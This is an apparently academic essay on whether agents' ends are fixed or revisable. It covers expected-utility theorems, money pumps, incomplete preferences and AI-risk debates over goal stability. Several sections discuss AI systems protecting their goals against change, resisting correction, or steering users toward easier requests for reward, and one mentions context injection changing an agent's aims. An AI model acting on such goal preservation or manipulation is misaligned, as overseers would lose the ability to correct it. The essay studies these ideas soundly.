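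Stable tastes explain less when they are vague. Dorstewitz considers a shopper who sees a pair of shoes and suddenly feels compelled to buy them. A defender of fixed ends can say that the shoes, or their advertising, made an older wish for beauty or popularity definite. But that wish was also consistent with buying many other things, or nothing. If seeing the shoes made the wish definite enough to act on, a pragmatist can describe the same event as the formation of an end.

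### Uncertainty about a fixed objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests another way for an agent to change course while its objective stays the same. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) explains that developers struggle to specify objectives precisely enough to avoid harmful surprises, so Russell wants machines to pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are.

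This could explain why the coding agent set out to rewrite a module but ended up preserving its odd behaviour. Suppose the agent at first thinks there is a 0.8 chance that its user mainly wants clean code and a 0.2 chance that the user mainly wants other programs to keep working. A rewrite is worth 10 in the first case and −10 in the second, while a cautious repair is worth 4 in the first and 8 in the second. The rewrite has an expected utility of 6 and the repair 4.8, so the agent begins the rewrite. When it discovers programs that depend on the odd behaviour, it lowers the chance that the user mainly wants clean code to 0.4. The rewrite now has an expected utility of −2 and the repair 6.4, so the agent switches to the repair, although its objective of satisfying the user has not changed.

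This account predicts that the agent will return to the rewrite if the user says that the other programs no longer matter. An agent that had come to value keeping those programs working would have some reason to object. Russell also argues that an uncertain machine will have an incentive to ask for guidance and to let people switch it off. But he is proposing a way to design machines, which doesn't show that agents trained by other methods have such an objective.

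Wright and Sparks think Russell should have gone further and had machines reason about which ends are good, since people sometimes want pointless or bad things. Their proposal is closer to Dewey's position, but even their machine could count as having one fixed objective, to do what is good, while its beliefs about what is good change. But this description needs some standard of goodness apart from the machine's own conclusions. In Russell's case, the user's wishes provide that standard, and an observer can check the machine's guesses against them. Without such a standard, "it learned what was good" and "it changed its ends" may describe the same event.

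### One decision rule for changing selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks how people should choose when they know that their values change. He wrote the book after spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He argues that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values.

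The simplest way for such a collective to choose is to average the selves' utilities. Suppose the man in the shop expects to care more about style once he has the better-paid job. His present self uses the first set of weights in the table and his future self uses the second. If both selves count equally, the plain suit scores 6.6 and the stylish one 6.0. If the present self counts for 0.3 and the future self for 0.7, the scores are about 5.9 and 6.6, so he buys the stylish suit. This calculation relies on the substantial assumption that the two selves' scores are on a common scale.

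The rule for combining the selves can stay the same, and an agent that follows it maximises something. But the rule presupposes that the agent's values change, so anyone who uses it to defend fixed ends has conceded much of what the pragmatist claimed. The rule is also advice about how to choose, and as a description it would fit only agents that anticipate changes in their own values and make sacrifices now for values they do not yet hold. Most of Dewey's examples are of people who do not foresee the change.

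*Alignment as a Dynamic Process* makes a related proposal for AI. It assigns a substantial probability to fundamental changes in the aims of very capable systems, and calls for researchers to design a "meta-function" to guide those changes. A fixed meta-function would determine which aims follow which but need not rank any outcomes, so it would not amount to a fixed end.

### A utility function that fits anything

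If every other method fails, a defender of fixed ends can look for a more general end. In Dorstewitz's example, a man shaves to look good so that he can impress an interviewer, get a job, earn money, and live a good life. If the good life is his ultimate end, any change lower in the chain is only a change of means. But growing a beard and turning down the job could also count as pursuing a good life.

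The same move can be made exact for any policy that picks one action in each situation. A history is a complete sequence of an agent's observations and actions. We can define a utility function that gives a history 1 if every action in it is the one the policy picks, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy then guarantees a utility of 1, and any departure from it yields 0. So every such policy maximises the expected value of some fixed utility function, even the policy of the robot in Rohin Shah's thought experiment that does nothing but twitch. For a policy that sometimes acts at random, the function can give a utility of 1 to every history the policy could produce. The policy still maximises expected utility, although the function no longer explains why it takes some actions more often than others.

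A function built this way can't predict anything, because the theorist has to know what the agent will do before writing the function down. Suppose the walker meets ten ditches, each with a different known chance of a fall, and either crosses or turns back at each. She could produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different records, and some utility function over histories fits each of them. The theory can make predictions once her utilities are restricted. Suppose they depend only on whether she reaches the lake, goes home or falls, and that she prefers the lake to a fall. She will then cross every ditch below a certain level of risk and none above it, which leaves only 11 possible records. With utilities of 10, 4 and −30 for these outcomes, the level is 0.15 and only one record is possible.

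Xu and Rivera's sparse reward functions are a restriction of this kind. The two researchers also tried an analogous idea on the language model Llama 2, fine-tuning some copies on maths problems with a training signal from one random token in each text and others with a signal from every token. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could tell the two kinds apart, even in models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. But the classifier detects which training signal a model received, not what end the model has.

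### Revision needs limits too

Pragmatists have the same problem. If the walker may revise her utilities after every ditch, she can again produce all 1,024 records. If she may revise them only once, after learning something at the fifth ditch, she can produce 36, because there are six possible records for the first five ditches and six for the last five. The hypothesis of a single revision is testable, but it is more flexible than the hypothesis of fixed ends, so it should have to fit the evidence better before anyone prefers it.

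Decision theorists can describe such changes formally. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley 2008) compares three models. In the first, only new information changes preferences. In the second, prior beliefs can change too, and in the third, so can fundamental desires. Revision is therefore compatible with the mathematics of expected utility, but this leaves open whether letting prior beliefs and fundamental desires change explains anything.

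In *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020) show how to limit that freedom. They count a change as deliberate if the person knows what prompted it and thinks the new behaviour is better. In their model, a person compares options by the attributes they treat as relevant, and can start or stop treating an attribute as relevant only after becoming aware of it. The underlying ranking of combinations of attributes never changes. For example, an employer might at first prefer a white candidate to an equally qualified Black candidate and later prefer the Black candidate. The model allows this reversal only if the employer has become aware of something new, such as an affirmative action policy. They point out that without such constraints, an observer could explain any change.

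A committed pragmatist may think this concedes too much to the fixed-utility view, because the model fixes both the ranking of attributes and a higher-level preference about which attributes to treat as relevant. The model also needs a lot of data, since it assumes that the observer knows what the person would choose from every set of options in every period. This data is easier to collect from trained agents. A researcher can save the context at one point in a task, make many copies, and give each copy a different choice, so that earlier questions don't affect later answers.

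### Revision, habit and drift

Suppose the walker who turned back at the ditch never goes to the lake again. She may still value the lake at 10 and be waiting for someone to build a bridge. She may now go to the wood instead, having noticed on the way home that she liked it more than she had ever liked the lake. She may turn back at the ditch every time out of habit. Or she may have forgotten about the lake, which would be drift.

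A new bridge would help distinguish these explanations. If she still does not go to the lake, that counts against the simple account with fixed utilities. But habit or drift would also keep her away, so evidence of revision would have to show that what she learned caused the change. For example, a companion who took the same walk without noticing the wood should still want to go to the lake. And if she hears that someone has cut the wood down, she should reconsider, whereas a person acting from habit would carry on as before.

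An AI agent that abandons its original task needs the same checks. It may have found a good reason to do something else, or a summary of its earlier work may have left out the instruction. The agent's explanation is some evidence, but a language model can write a plausible reason for a change that had another cause.

### Four tests

If an agent's ends are fixed, the rates at which it trades one quality for another should stay the same across contexts, once the researcher has allowed for differences in what each option leads to. With the man's usual weights, one point of durability is worth five points of style, but with the interview weights it is worth a seventh of a point. Allowing for differences in outcome is difficult here, since a suit for an interview and a suit for gardening are different outcomes. Unstable rates count against a simple fixed utility function, but they might come from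 revised ends, from habits tied to particular settings, or from sensitivity to wording.

A second test is whether learning about means changes how an agent values an end afterwards. The researcher lets the agent discover an obstacle, removes the obstacle, and then offers the original end again. An agent with fixed ends should value the end as much as before, once it knows the obstacle is gone. If the agent now values the end more or less, the researcher should compare it with an agent that spent as long on the task without learning about the means. A similar change in both agents would point to drift.

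One test is whether the agent protects its present ends. Suppose someone offers the man a free course that would teach him to love style and lead him to buy the stylish suit. By his usual weights he would lose 8.4 − 4.6 = 3.8, so he has a reason to refuse if his ends are fixed and he judges only by those weights. A revising agent might accept a change that came with good reasons and resist one forced on it, so it matters whether the agent's resistance depends on the reasons it receives. A lack of resistance does not rule out fixed ends, because an agent with Russell's objective would welcome correction, and another might not foresee the change.

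A final test is whether a simple fixed utility function predicts new behaviour. A researcher could estimate the walker's utilities from six ditches and use them to predict what she does at the other four. The researcher has to decide beforehand which outcomes the function covers and how many numbers it may contain. Otherwise, they could keep adding outcomes and numbers until the function merely restated the record of her choices. They also have to compare the function with other models, including one in which the agent revises its end at a stated point and one in which the agent repeats whatever it last did in a similar situation. If the repetition model predicts the four new choices as well as the other two do, the results give no reason to attribute either a fixed utility function or a revised end to the agent.

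## Coherence arguments when an agent's ends change

According to coherence arguments, any sufficiently capable agent will end up acting as if it had a fixed utility function, because an agent that does not will accept losses it could have avoided. A defender of the expected-utility model can therefore argue for it without finding such a function in an agent's past behaviour. These arguments start from a theorem about an agent's preferences at a single time, so applying them to an agent whose ends change requires further assumptions.

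### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, from the 1940s, concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a known probability. X ≿ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means that it likes X more. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), gives the four axioms in this form:

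| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X |
| Transitivity | Its comparisons carry over from one pair to the next | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which it prefers | If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z |
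| Continuity | If Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that

X ≿ Y exactly when Σ P(o | X) × U(o) ≥ Σ P(o | Y) × U(o)

Here we derive the agent's utilities from its preferences. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example is indifferent between a working patch and a lottery with a 0.6 chance of a working rewrite and a 0.4 chance of failure. Continuity, together with the other axioms, guarantees that some such probability exists. If a working rewrite has a utility of 10 and failure has 0, a working patch must have a utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Independence lets us replace the working patch with its equivalent lottery inside a larger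 lottery. A patch that works with probability 0.9 is therefore as good as a rewrite that works with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the agent prefers a rewrite that works with probability 0.6 to that patch.

None of the axioms refers to time, so an agent could satisfy all four with one utility function on Monday and another on Tuesday. The theorem therefore allows the kind of change Dewey described, and ruling it out requires another argument.

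### The dean's three contracts

The best-known defence of the axioms is the money-pump argument. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the first published example, from 1955. A candidate for a university post holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the more prestigious post pays only slightly less. But the candidate also prefers C to A, because C pays much more, and so the three preferences violate transitivity.

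The dean charges $20 each time to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The candidate prefers the new contract each time and pays. After three exchanges the candidate has the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version of the argument in which each swap costs a penny, and warns that this simple form has a serious flaw. A candidate who knows the whole sequence in advance can stop early. They foresee that if they accept the second offer, they will also pay for the last exchange, so they are choosing between keeping C and ending up with A at a loss. They keep C, having paid $20 for a contract they prefer to the one they started with.

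Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) closed this escape in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* by putting the payment first. With the dean's contracts, the candidate can pay $20 at the start to keep A and receive no offers. If the candidate refuses to pay, the dean offers B, and if the candidate refuses B, the dean offers C. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take C over A. Refusing B would therefore lead to C, and they prefer B to C, so refusing to pay leads to B. They prefer A less $20 to B, so they pay, although they could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

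Two of the argument's conditions matter for agents with changing ends. The agent must know everything the trader knows, since Gustafsson accepts that losing to someone better informed need not be irrational. The agent's preferences must also stay the same from the first offer to the last. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in revising one's preferences but sets the matter aside, because the argument is meant to show that something is wrong with the cyclic preferences themselves. It therefore succeeds if the candidate has to give up those preferences to escape the dean.

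### From money pumps to advanced AI

Stephen Omohundro brought this reasoning into the study of AI. His *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) tried to derive expected utility from an absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. In *The Basic AI Drives* he argued that a system with goals will want to be rational, so it will turn its goals into a utility function and then protect that function from change. Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote of a family of coherence theorems that all point to expected utility. On his account, an agent whose behaviour does not fit expected utility must in some way be defeating its own purposes, like someone who pays a cent to throw a switch and another cent to throw it back.

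Thornley reconstructs the common argument in three steps. First, theorems show that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy if it cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Second, sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies. Third, it follows that such AI will be representable as maximising expected utility. Writers usually go on to predict that it will seek power and resist changes to its goals.

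Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), accepts that a much more intelligent agent will look coherent to people, since it could find and fix any failure that they could find. But he argues that this implies very little. Even the twitching robot maximises some utility function, so maximising one does not make an agent goal-directed. Another of his examples is an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. Nobody can exploit these agents, because they have no preferences in the ordinary sense. They could even be intelligent, if they contained an accurate model of the world that did not affect their actions.

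Shah agrees that nobody would build such a thing, but points out that this is a claim about the people who build AI and cannot be derived from coherence. He also expects an agent that explicitly represents a utility function to pursue goals in most cases, because only a fairly simple function can be represented explicitly. His objection is therefore to inferring goals from intelligence alone.

The objection applies equally to fixed ends, since some function over histories also fits an agent that pursues A on Monday and B on Tuesday. Gustafsson recognizes that money pumps would prove nothing if people could always remove the inconsistency by describing outcomes more finely. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that it is irrational to value having kept to a plan or escaped a money pump for its own sake. Even if he is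 right, a network may have learned to respond to such differences.

### Options that an agent cannot rank

Thornley attacks the first step of the argument by going through the theorems its defenders cite. Several are representation theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which do not involve losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose, but they put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

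One commenter on the post called its title plainly wrong, because the theorems exist and bear on coherence, and asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. The complaint about the title is reasonable, but Thornley's narrower claim still holds. None of the cited theorems proves that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility will in some situation follow a dominated strategy.

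Completeness is the axiom most in doubt. Thornley imagines an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers neither, and it still has no preference when a dollar is added to the egg. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg with the dollar, so it has what philosophers call a preferential gap. Such an agent might exchange the egg for the album and then the album for the egg less a dollar, losing a dollar even though it had no preference against either exchange.

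Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. If it has given up the egg, it will not later accept the egg minus a dollar. This policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards from them.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* sets out a more elaborate pump for such agents. In the egg and album case, the agent holds the egg and can pay $1 to keep it and face no further choices. If it refuses, it can pay $2 to keep the egg. If it refuses again, it can take the album. If it refuses that too, it chooses between keeping the egg for nothing and taking the album and paying $1.

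- At the last offer the agent might do either, since it prefers neither.
- At the third, refusing the album might leave it with the album less $1 and cannot lead to anything it likes better than the album. A cautious agent takes the album.
- At the second, it therefore faces a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again it might do either.
- At the first, refusing might cost it $2 and cannot lead to anything it likes better than the egg less $1. So it pays $1 for an egg it could have kept for nothing.

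An agent that follows Thornley's policy avoids this loss. If it refuses the first three offers, it has turned down the album, so it will not accept the album less $1 at the last offer. It then keeps the egg without paying anything, and it can foresee this from the start.

Gustafsson would object that options the agent turned down earlier are a sunk cost. His argument assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies the same assumption as the critical one. Thornley answers that a prediction about AI needs a different premise, that advanced agents will in fact ignore what they turned down, and that there is little reason to believe this premise. His answer seems right for language-model agents, at least while the record of earlier offers stays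 in their context.

An agent that refuses to go backwards can still miss a certain gain. Suppose it can exchange the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. If it trades only for things it strictly prefers, it will never make the first exchange. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which is meant to make agents take certain gains as well as avoid certain losses. Among the plans that are still available and acceptable to it, the agent chooses one that was not already worse than another. Here, keeping the egg is worse than exchanging twice, so the agent rules it out. It may still stop at the album or go on to the egg plus a dollar.

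Critics reply that an agent following such a rule fills the gaps in its preferences as it goes, so an observer could describe the agent as pursuing a complete ranking in each run. That may be true, but the observer could not have written down the ranking beforehand, because before the first choice there was no fact about whether the agent would hold on to the egg or the album. This is close to Dewey's view that people start with conflicting preferences and form a single one by choosing. Filling gaps this way falls short of revision, though, since the agent has learned nothing new about either object.

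The economists Cubitt and Sugden had already shown in *On money pumps* (2001) that behaviour can break all the usual consistency assumptions about preferences, yet be invulnerable to exploitation by money pumps and miss no opportunities. They needed two further conditions to derive a consistent ranking.

### Wanting A on Monday and B on Tuesday

Suppose an agent's preferences are complete and transitive on each day but change from Monday to Tuesday. The agent starts with a claim to B and will receive either A or B on Wednesday. On Monday it values A at 10 and B at 5, and on Tuesday it values A at 5 and B at 10. A trader charges 1 for each swap.

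| What the agent does | Result | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never swaps | B | 5 | 10 |
| Swaps on Monday only | A, 1 poorer | 9 | 4 |
| Swaps on both days | B, 2 poorer | 3 | 8 |

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now without considering whether it will follow through. Suppose it starts with B. On Monday it prefers A and pays $1 to swap, expecting to keep A. On Tuesday it prefers B and pays $1 to swap back. It ends up with B again but $2 poorer, which is worse than never swapping by either day's values.

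The loss depends on A being useless until Wednesday. If the agent could have used A on Monday, it would have paid 2 for a day's use, which might be a fair price, much as people who rent skis and later return them are not being exploited.

A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and plans around them. On Monday it sees that swapping would leave it with B again and 2 poorer, so it keeps B and loses nothing. But a trader can exploit this foresight too. Suppose the agent starts with A, and the trader announces that it will offer B for 1 on Tuesday unless the agent pays 5 on Monday. The agent knows it would accept Tuesday's offer. By Monday's values, that outcome is worth 5 − 1 = 4, while paying to keep A is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent pays. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing both offers, which is better than paying 5 to keep A by the values of either day.

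A resolute chooser makes a plan and keeps to it, even if it later prefers to do something else. It could swap on Monday and refuse to swap back on Tuesday, an outcome worth 9 by Monday's values. Gustafsson argues against resolute choice in general. He holds that acting against what one prefers all things considered is irrational, and that an agent whose preferences change to fit the plan has given up the preferences in question. An agent that always kept to Monday's plan also could never act on what it learned on Tuesday, a drawback that matters particularly to a pragmatist.

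The agent in this example may not be irrational. The philosopher Brian Hedden has compared a person's successive selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Gustafsson replies that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma have different preferences, whereas the agent's preferences never change in his money pumps, so its successive selves should be able to coordinate. That reply does not work when ends change, because Monday's self and Tuesday's self want different things. Their joint loss may result from that conflict rather than from a fault in the preferences of either.

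### Revising only on news

The agent above changes its mind on a schedule, without learning anything. The following calculation is for an agent that revises its ends only when it learns something new. It was worked out for this reference and is not a published result.

Let Dₜ be the most an agent would pay on day t to hold A instead of B. A negative Dₜ means it would pay to hold B instead. Suppose D₁ = 3, and news on Tuesday will either raise D to 7 or lower it to −1, with equal probability. The average of 7 and −1 is 3, so the expected change is zero.

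Let D be how much more the agent values A than B. A trader who cannot foresee the news charges the agent 3 to switch from B to A on Monday and has to switch it back on Tuesday. If D has fallen to −1, the agent pays 1 to switch back, and the trader makes 4 in total. If D has risen to 7, the trader must pay the agent 7 to switch back, and loses 4 in total. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the trader's average profit is 0. If D had been certain to fall to −1, the trader would have made 4 every time.

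The same holds over any fixed number of days. Let hₜ be 1 if the agent holds A from day t to day t + 1, and 0 if it holds B. If the agent starts and finishes with B, the trader's profit is at most

G = Σ hₜ (Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

Let Iₜ be everything the trader knows on day t. If the trader chooses hₜ using only Iₜ, and if E(Dₜ₊₁ | Iₜ) = Dₜ, then each term of the sum has an expected value of zero. So the trader cannot profit on average, however it times its offers.

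This result assumes that the agent never accepts a price worse than its current D, that money is worth the same to it every day, and that the trader has to restore the agent's original holding at the end. Without the last assumption, the trader could take 3 on Monday, take another 1 on Tuesday if D fell, and do nothing if D rose. The trader would gain cash either way, but if D rose, the agent would be left with something it values at 7 more than B, so this is ordinary trade.

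The most demanding assumption is that the changes average out to zero, which may be false even when the news is unforeseeable. If D₂ is equally likely to be 5 or −1, nobody can foresee which it will be, but the average is 2, so a trader who charges 3 on Monday gains 1 on average. A coding agent that nearly always becomes more cautious after reading old code would have this weakness, even if it had no idea what the code would contain. It could remove the weakness by being somewhat more cautious before it started reading.

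The trader must also have no influence over the news. People can often influence the news when the agent is a language model, because anyone who can add text to its context may be able to change what it pursues. If a trader could raise and lower D at will, the agent would lose money on every round, however reasonable each revision seemed. The agent would need to be suspicious of news from anyone who would gain if it changed its mind.

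An agent that is learning about a fixed utility function automatically meets the averaging condition if it has accurate probabilities and updates them correctly, because its present estimate is already the average of its possible later ones. An agent whose ends change is not guaranteed to meet the condition. If it does, its D on each day is also the best available forecast of its final D. A defender of fixed ends can then say that the agent was learning about one utility function all along, and we could check this only against the agent's own final verdict.

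### Whether coherence is worth the trouble

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that rationality does not require the axioms, so a rational agent need not comply with expected utility theory. Thornley takes no position on whether rationality requires them. Rules like Thornley's and Petersen's protect an agent with incomplete preferences, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see as some reason to doubt Gustafsson's principle that only the options still open matter. They add that many decision theorists already require not completeness but only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences coherently.

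Even if the arguments for the axioms succeeded, obeying them might be impractical for an AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can compute choices that satisfy the axioms in a reasonable time, so it has to approximate. They also cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who argued in 2023 that behaving as an expected-utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. An AI might therefore protect itself against the kinds of exploitation it is likely to meet and leave its other inconsistencies alone.

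The strength of Bales's argument depends on how often anyone tries to exploit AI agents. Gustafsson's book is about what rationality requires, so he does not claim that money pumps are likely or that cyclic preferences usually do harm. A prediction about AI needs a claim of that kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention an argument from economics that competition drives money-pumping traders out of the market, which would leave incoherent agents fairly safe. But developers run many copies of the same model, so a trader who finds a weakness in one copy could exploit it in all the others.

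Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see incomplete preferences as a possible safety feature. Suppose developers give an assistant a reward function for each kind of request, and it adds up the rewards across requests. If difficult requests earn 2 per step and easy ones earn 5, ten steps earn 20 on difficult requests and 50 on easy ones, so the assistant has a reason to talk users into asking for easy things. They propose instead an agent that ranks courses of action only when they involve the same requests at the same times, and has preferential gaps between the rest. It would work hard at whatever it was asked to do but would not reliably try to influence what people asked for. They admit that it is unclear how to build such an agent at scale.

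In this design, the agent's aims change because a user has asked for something else, so the change is not revision in Dewey's sense. But if the agent also followed a rule like Petersen's, it would pursue different ends in different contexts and avoid certain losses without having an overall ranking of those ends.

### What a revising agent has to avoid

Coherence arguments give an agent with revisable ends good reason to avoid a series of choices that its earlier and later ends both rank below another series it could have foreseen. An agent whose ends change on a predictable schedule risks making such choices. The risk is much lower when its ends change in response to new information, as long as the changes do not tend in a predictable direction and nobody who profits from them controls the information.

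An agent can incur this loss without a trader. A coding agent that converts a file from tabs to spaces and back to tabs has used part of its budget and ended up with the same file. If it changed back because it learned that another program needed the tabs, the reversal was probably sensible. If it learned nothing in between, it acted much like Yudkowsky's person with the switch. Training that penalises wasted steps should make reversals without new information rarer, but it gives no general reason to expect fewer reversals prompted by a discovery. Researchers could count the two kinds separately.

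The arguments leave open where an agent's ends come from, whether any of them last, and whether an agent that foresees a change in its ends will try to prevent it. Whether it will depends on whether it judges the change by its present ends alone. A constant utility function protects against predictable reversals, but a habit can too. A candidate who always kept the first contract offered would lose nothing to the dean, even if unable to say which of the three was best.

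## Arguments over whether capable AI must settle on a fixed goal

An agent can avoid money pumps without a fixed goal, so coherence arguments alone do not show that a capable AI would have one. Many writers on AI risk have nonetheless assumed that it would, and in 2022 nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about language models, asked them why.

### A goal that nothing inside can change

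In the picture that nostalgebraist questioned, an AI has a single terminal goal, which it pursues for its own sake. This goal is wrapped around the rest of the mind and determines which abilities the AI uses and what it uses them for. For example, an AI that wants paperclips might play chess for prize money. During the game, a chess routine aims at checkmate, and the paperclip goal doesn't help it choose moves. Control runs only from the goal to the abilities, so nothing the AI learns from chess or anything else can change what it ultimately wants.

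Nostalgebraist accepted that an AI with this structure would protect its goal, but that doesn't explain how an AI would come to have the structure. Humans became much more capable than other apes without it, and people's general abilities seem to work for whatever goal they have. The Go program AlphaGo does have something like a wrapper, a search procedure that always looks for a win, but its network plays very well without the search.

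In a follow-up post, nostalgebraist described a child who loves spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses (a kind of disordered magnet) at thirty. A mind with a wrapper would use the thirty-year-old's abilities to serve the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. It could recognise that the idea was confused and still have no wish to improve it. Dewey would have agreed with nostalgebraist that people's values have to change along with their understanding of the things they value. The example works best against a badly chosen goal, though. An agent with Russell's objective of satisfying its user could learn a great deal about what satisfies the user without changing its objective.

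### The werewolf's bargain

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, replied that goals might well start out unstable and become stable later. His example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want different things, so once human Alice is capable enough, she will try to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Or the two could agree to merge into a single agent with a compromise goal, which both would prefer to undoing each other's work every month.

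Suppose Alice has 100 units of resources and the struggle between her two sides uses up 40, leaving 30 for each side's projects. If they stop fighting and divide everything equally, each side gets 50. They would gain just as much from an agreement under which each side keeps its own goal and leaves the other's share alone. The argument therefore gives unstable agents a reason to stop fighting themselves, but adopting a single permanent goal is only one way to do that.

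Alice also changes on a schedule and learns nothing from it. The spaceship enthusiast, by contrast, knows things at thirty that they did not know at eight, and at eight they might have been glad to hear that they would learn them. Bensinger's argument holds only if each temporary self judges the future by its own present goals and can alter its successors. A coding agent whose goal changes halfway through an afternoon's task may not foresee the change.

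Training might produce stability even if the agent never aims at it. Bensinger attributes to Yudkowsky the view that more stable systems are better at steering events, so a process that selects for success will tend to favour them. Others have argued similarly that research requires long-term goals. A researcher who goes after ice cream whenever they see it gets less done, and someone who ignores money every Tuesday will regret it on Wednesday. These examples support staying with a project until it is finished. They are weaker support for having one goal across all projects, since developers mostly reward agents for finishing whatever task a user sets, and those tasks differ from user to user.

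### New values for new situations

Quintin Pope, a researcher who helped develop shard theory, gave nearly the opposite answer to Bensinger's. Pope thinks that a learning system's values depend on its situation and change as it encounters new situations. Sometimes adopting a new value can serve its existing ones. For example, someone raised to be kind and not to steal may find that these principles don't help much in choosing between charities, and so become interested in utilitarianism. But utilitarianism also has implications for stealing and kindness, so the person looks for cases where it conflicts with their existing values, and then restricts, modifies or abandons it.

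This resembles Dewey's account of deliberation, in which existing tendencies conflict and alter one another until the person can act. It also explains how an agent could protect its values while revising them, since the old values determine how much influence the new one gets. Pope concedes, however, that if sufficiently rational parts of the agent represent the competing values, those parts should agree on a joint policy that makes the whole agent act as though it had a utility function. Pope and Bensinger therefore disagree mainly about how a very capable agent would reach that state and what it would then value, and less about whether it might reach it. If new situations keep arising, the agent's values may never settle.

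### Must a rational agent keep its goal?

A common illustration of Bostrom's argument for goal preservation is that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed and can foresee what he would do after taking it. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* notes that the argument assumes an agent intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter its utility function.

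Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines this kind of rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day, doesn't press it, and wakes up with no interest in the wall. She worked towards the goal while she had it and stopped only once she had lost it. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to take a required means to an end she has at the time.

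Critics in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied that there is such a moment, when Marian decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. The paper anticipates this objection and answers that the wall can only go unpainted after Marian has stopped caring, so she never fails at a goal while she has it. One critic responded that irrationality consists in neglecting the means, whether or not the failure comes later. This seems right. Someone who throws away the only key to a room they need to enter tomorrow is already irrational when they throw it away.

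Much of the disagreement was about what a goal is. One commenter wrote down two things an agent might maximise. Let V₀ be the way it values situations now, Vₜ the way it will value them at time t, and sₜ the situation at that time:

E( Σ V₀(sₜ) )  or  E( Σ Vₜ(sₜ) )

An agent that maximises the first sum judges the whole future by its present values, so Marian presses the button if a blue wall is worth 10 to her now and an unfinished one 0. If she maximises the second sum instead, she judges each moment by the values she will have then. Suppose that, unless she presses the button, she will wake up wanting the wall left alone and will value an unfinished wall at 12. This gives her a reason not to press it, and a stronger reason to acquire a goal that is even easier to satisfy. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved similar results about agents that can modify themselves. An agent that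 looks only one step ahead may have no preference about the button.

Southan, who took part in the discussion, denied that the argument assumed any of these agents, saying that it concerns what rationality forbids and does not predict what an AI will do. Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that an AI might protect its goals for some other reason, such as resembling humans. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, objected that a goal in this sense no longer has the properties of a desire. Herd argued that a mechanism that picks whatever actions it expects to bring about a blue wall will also pick the button.

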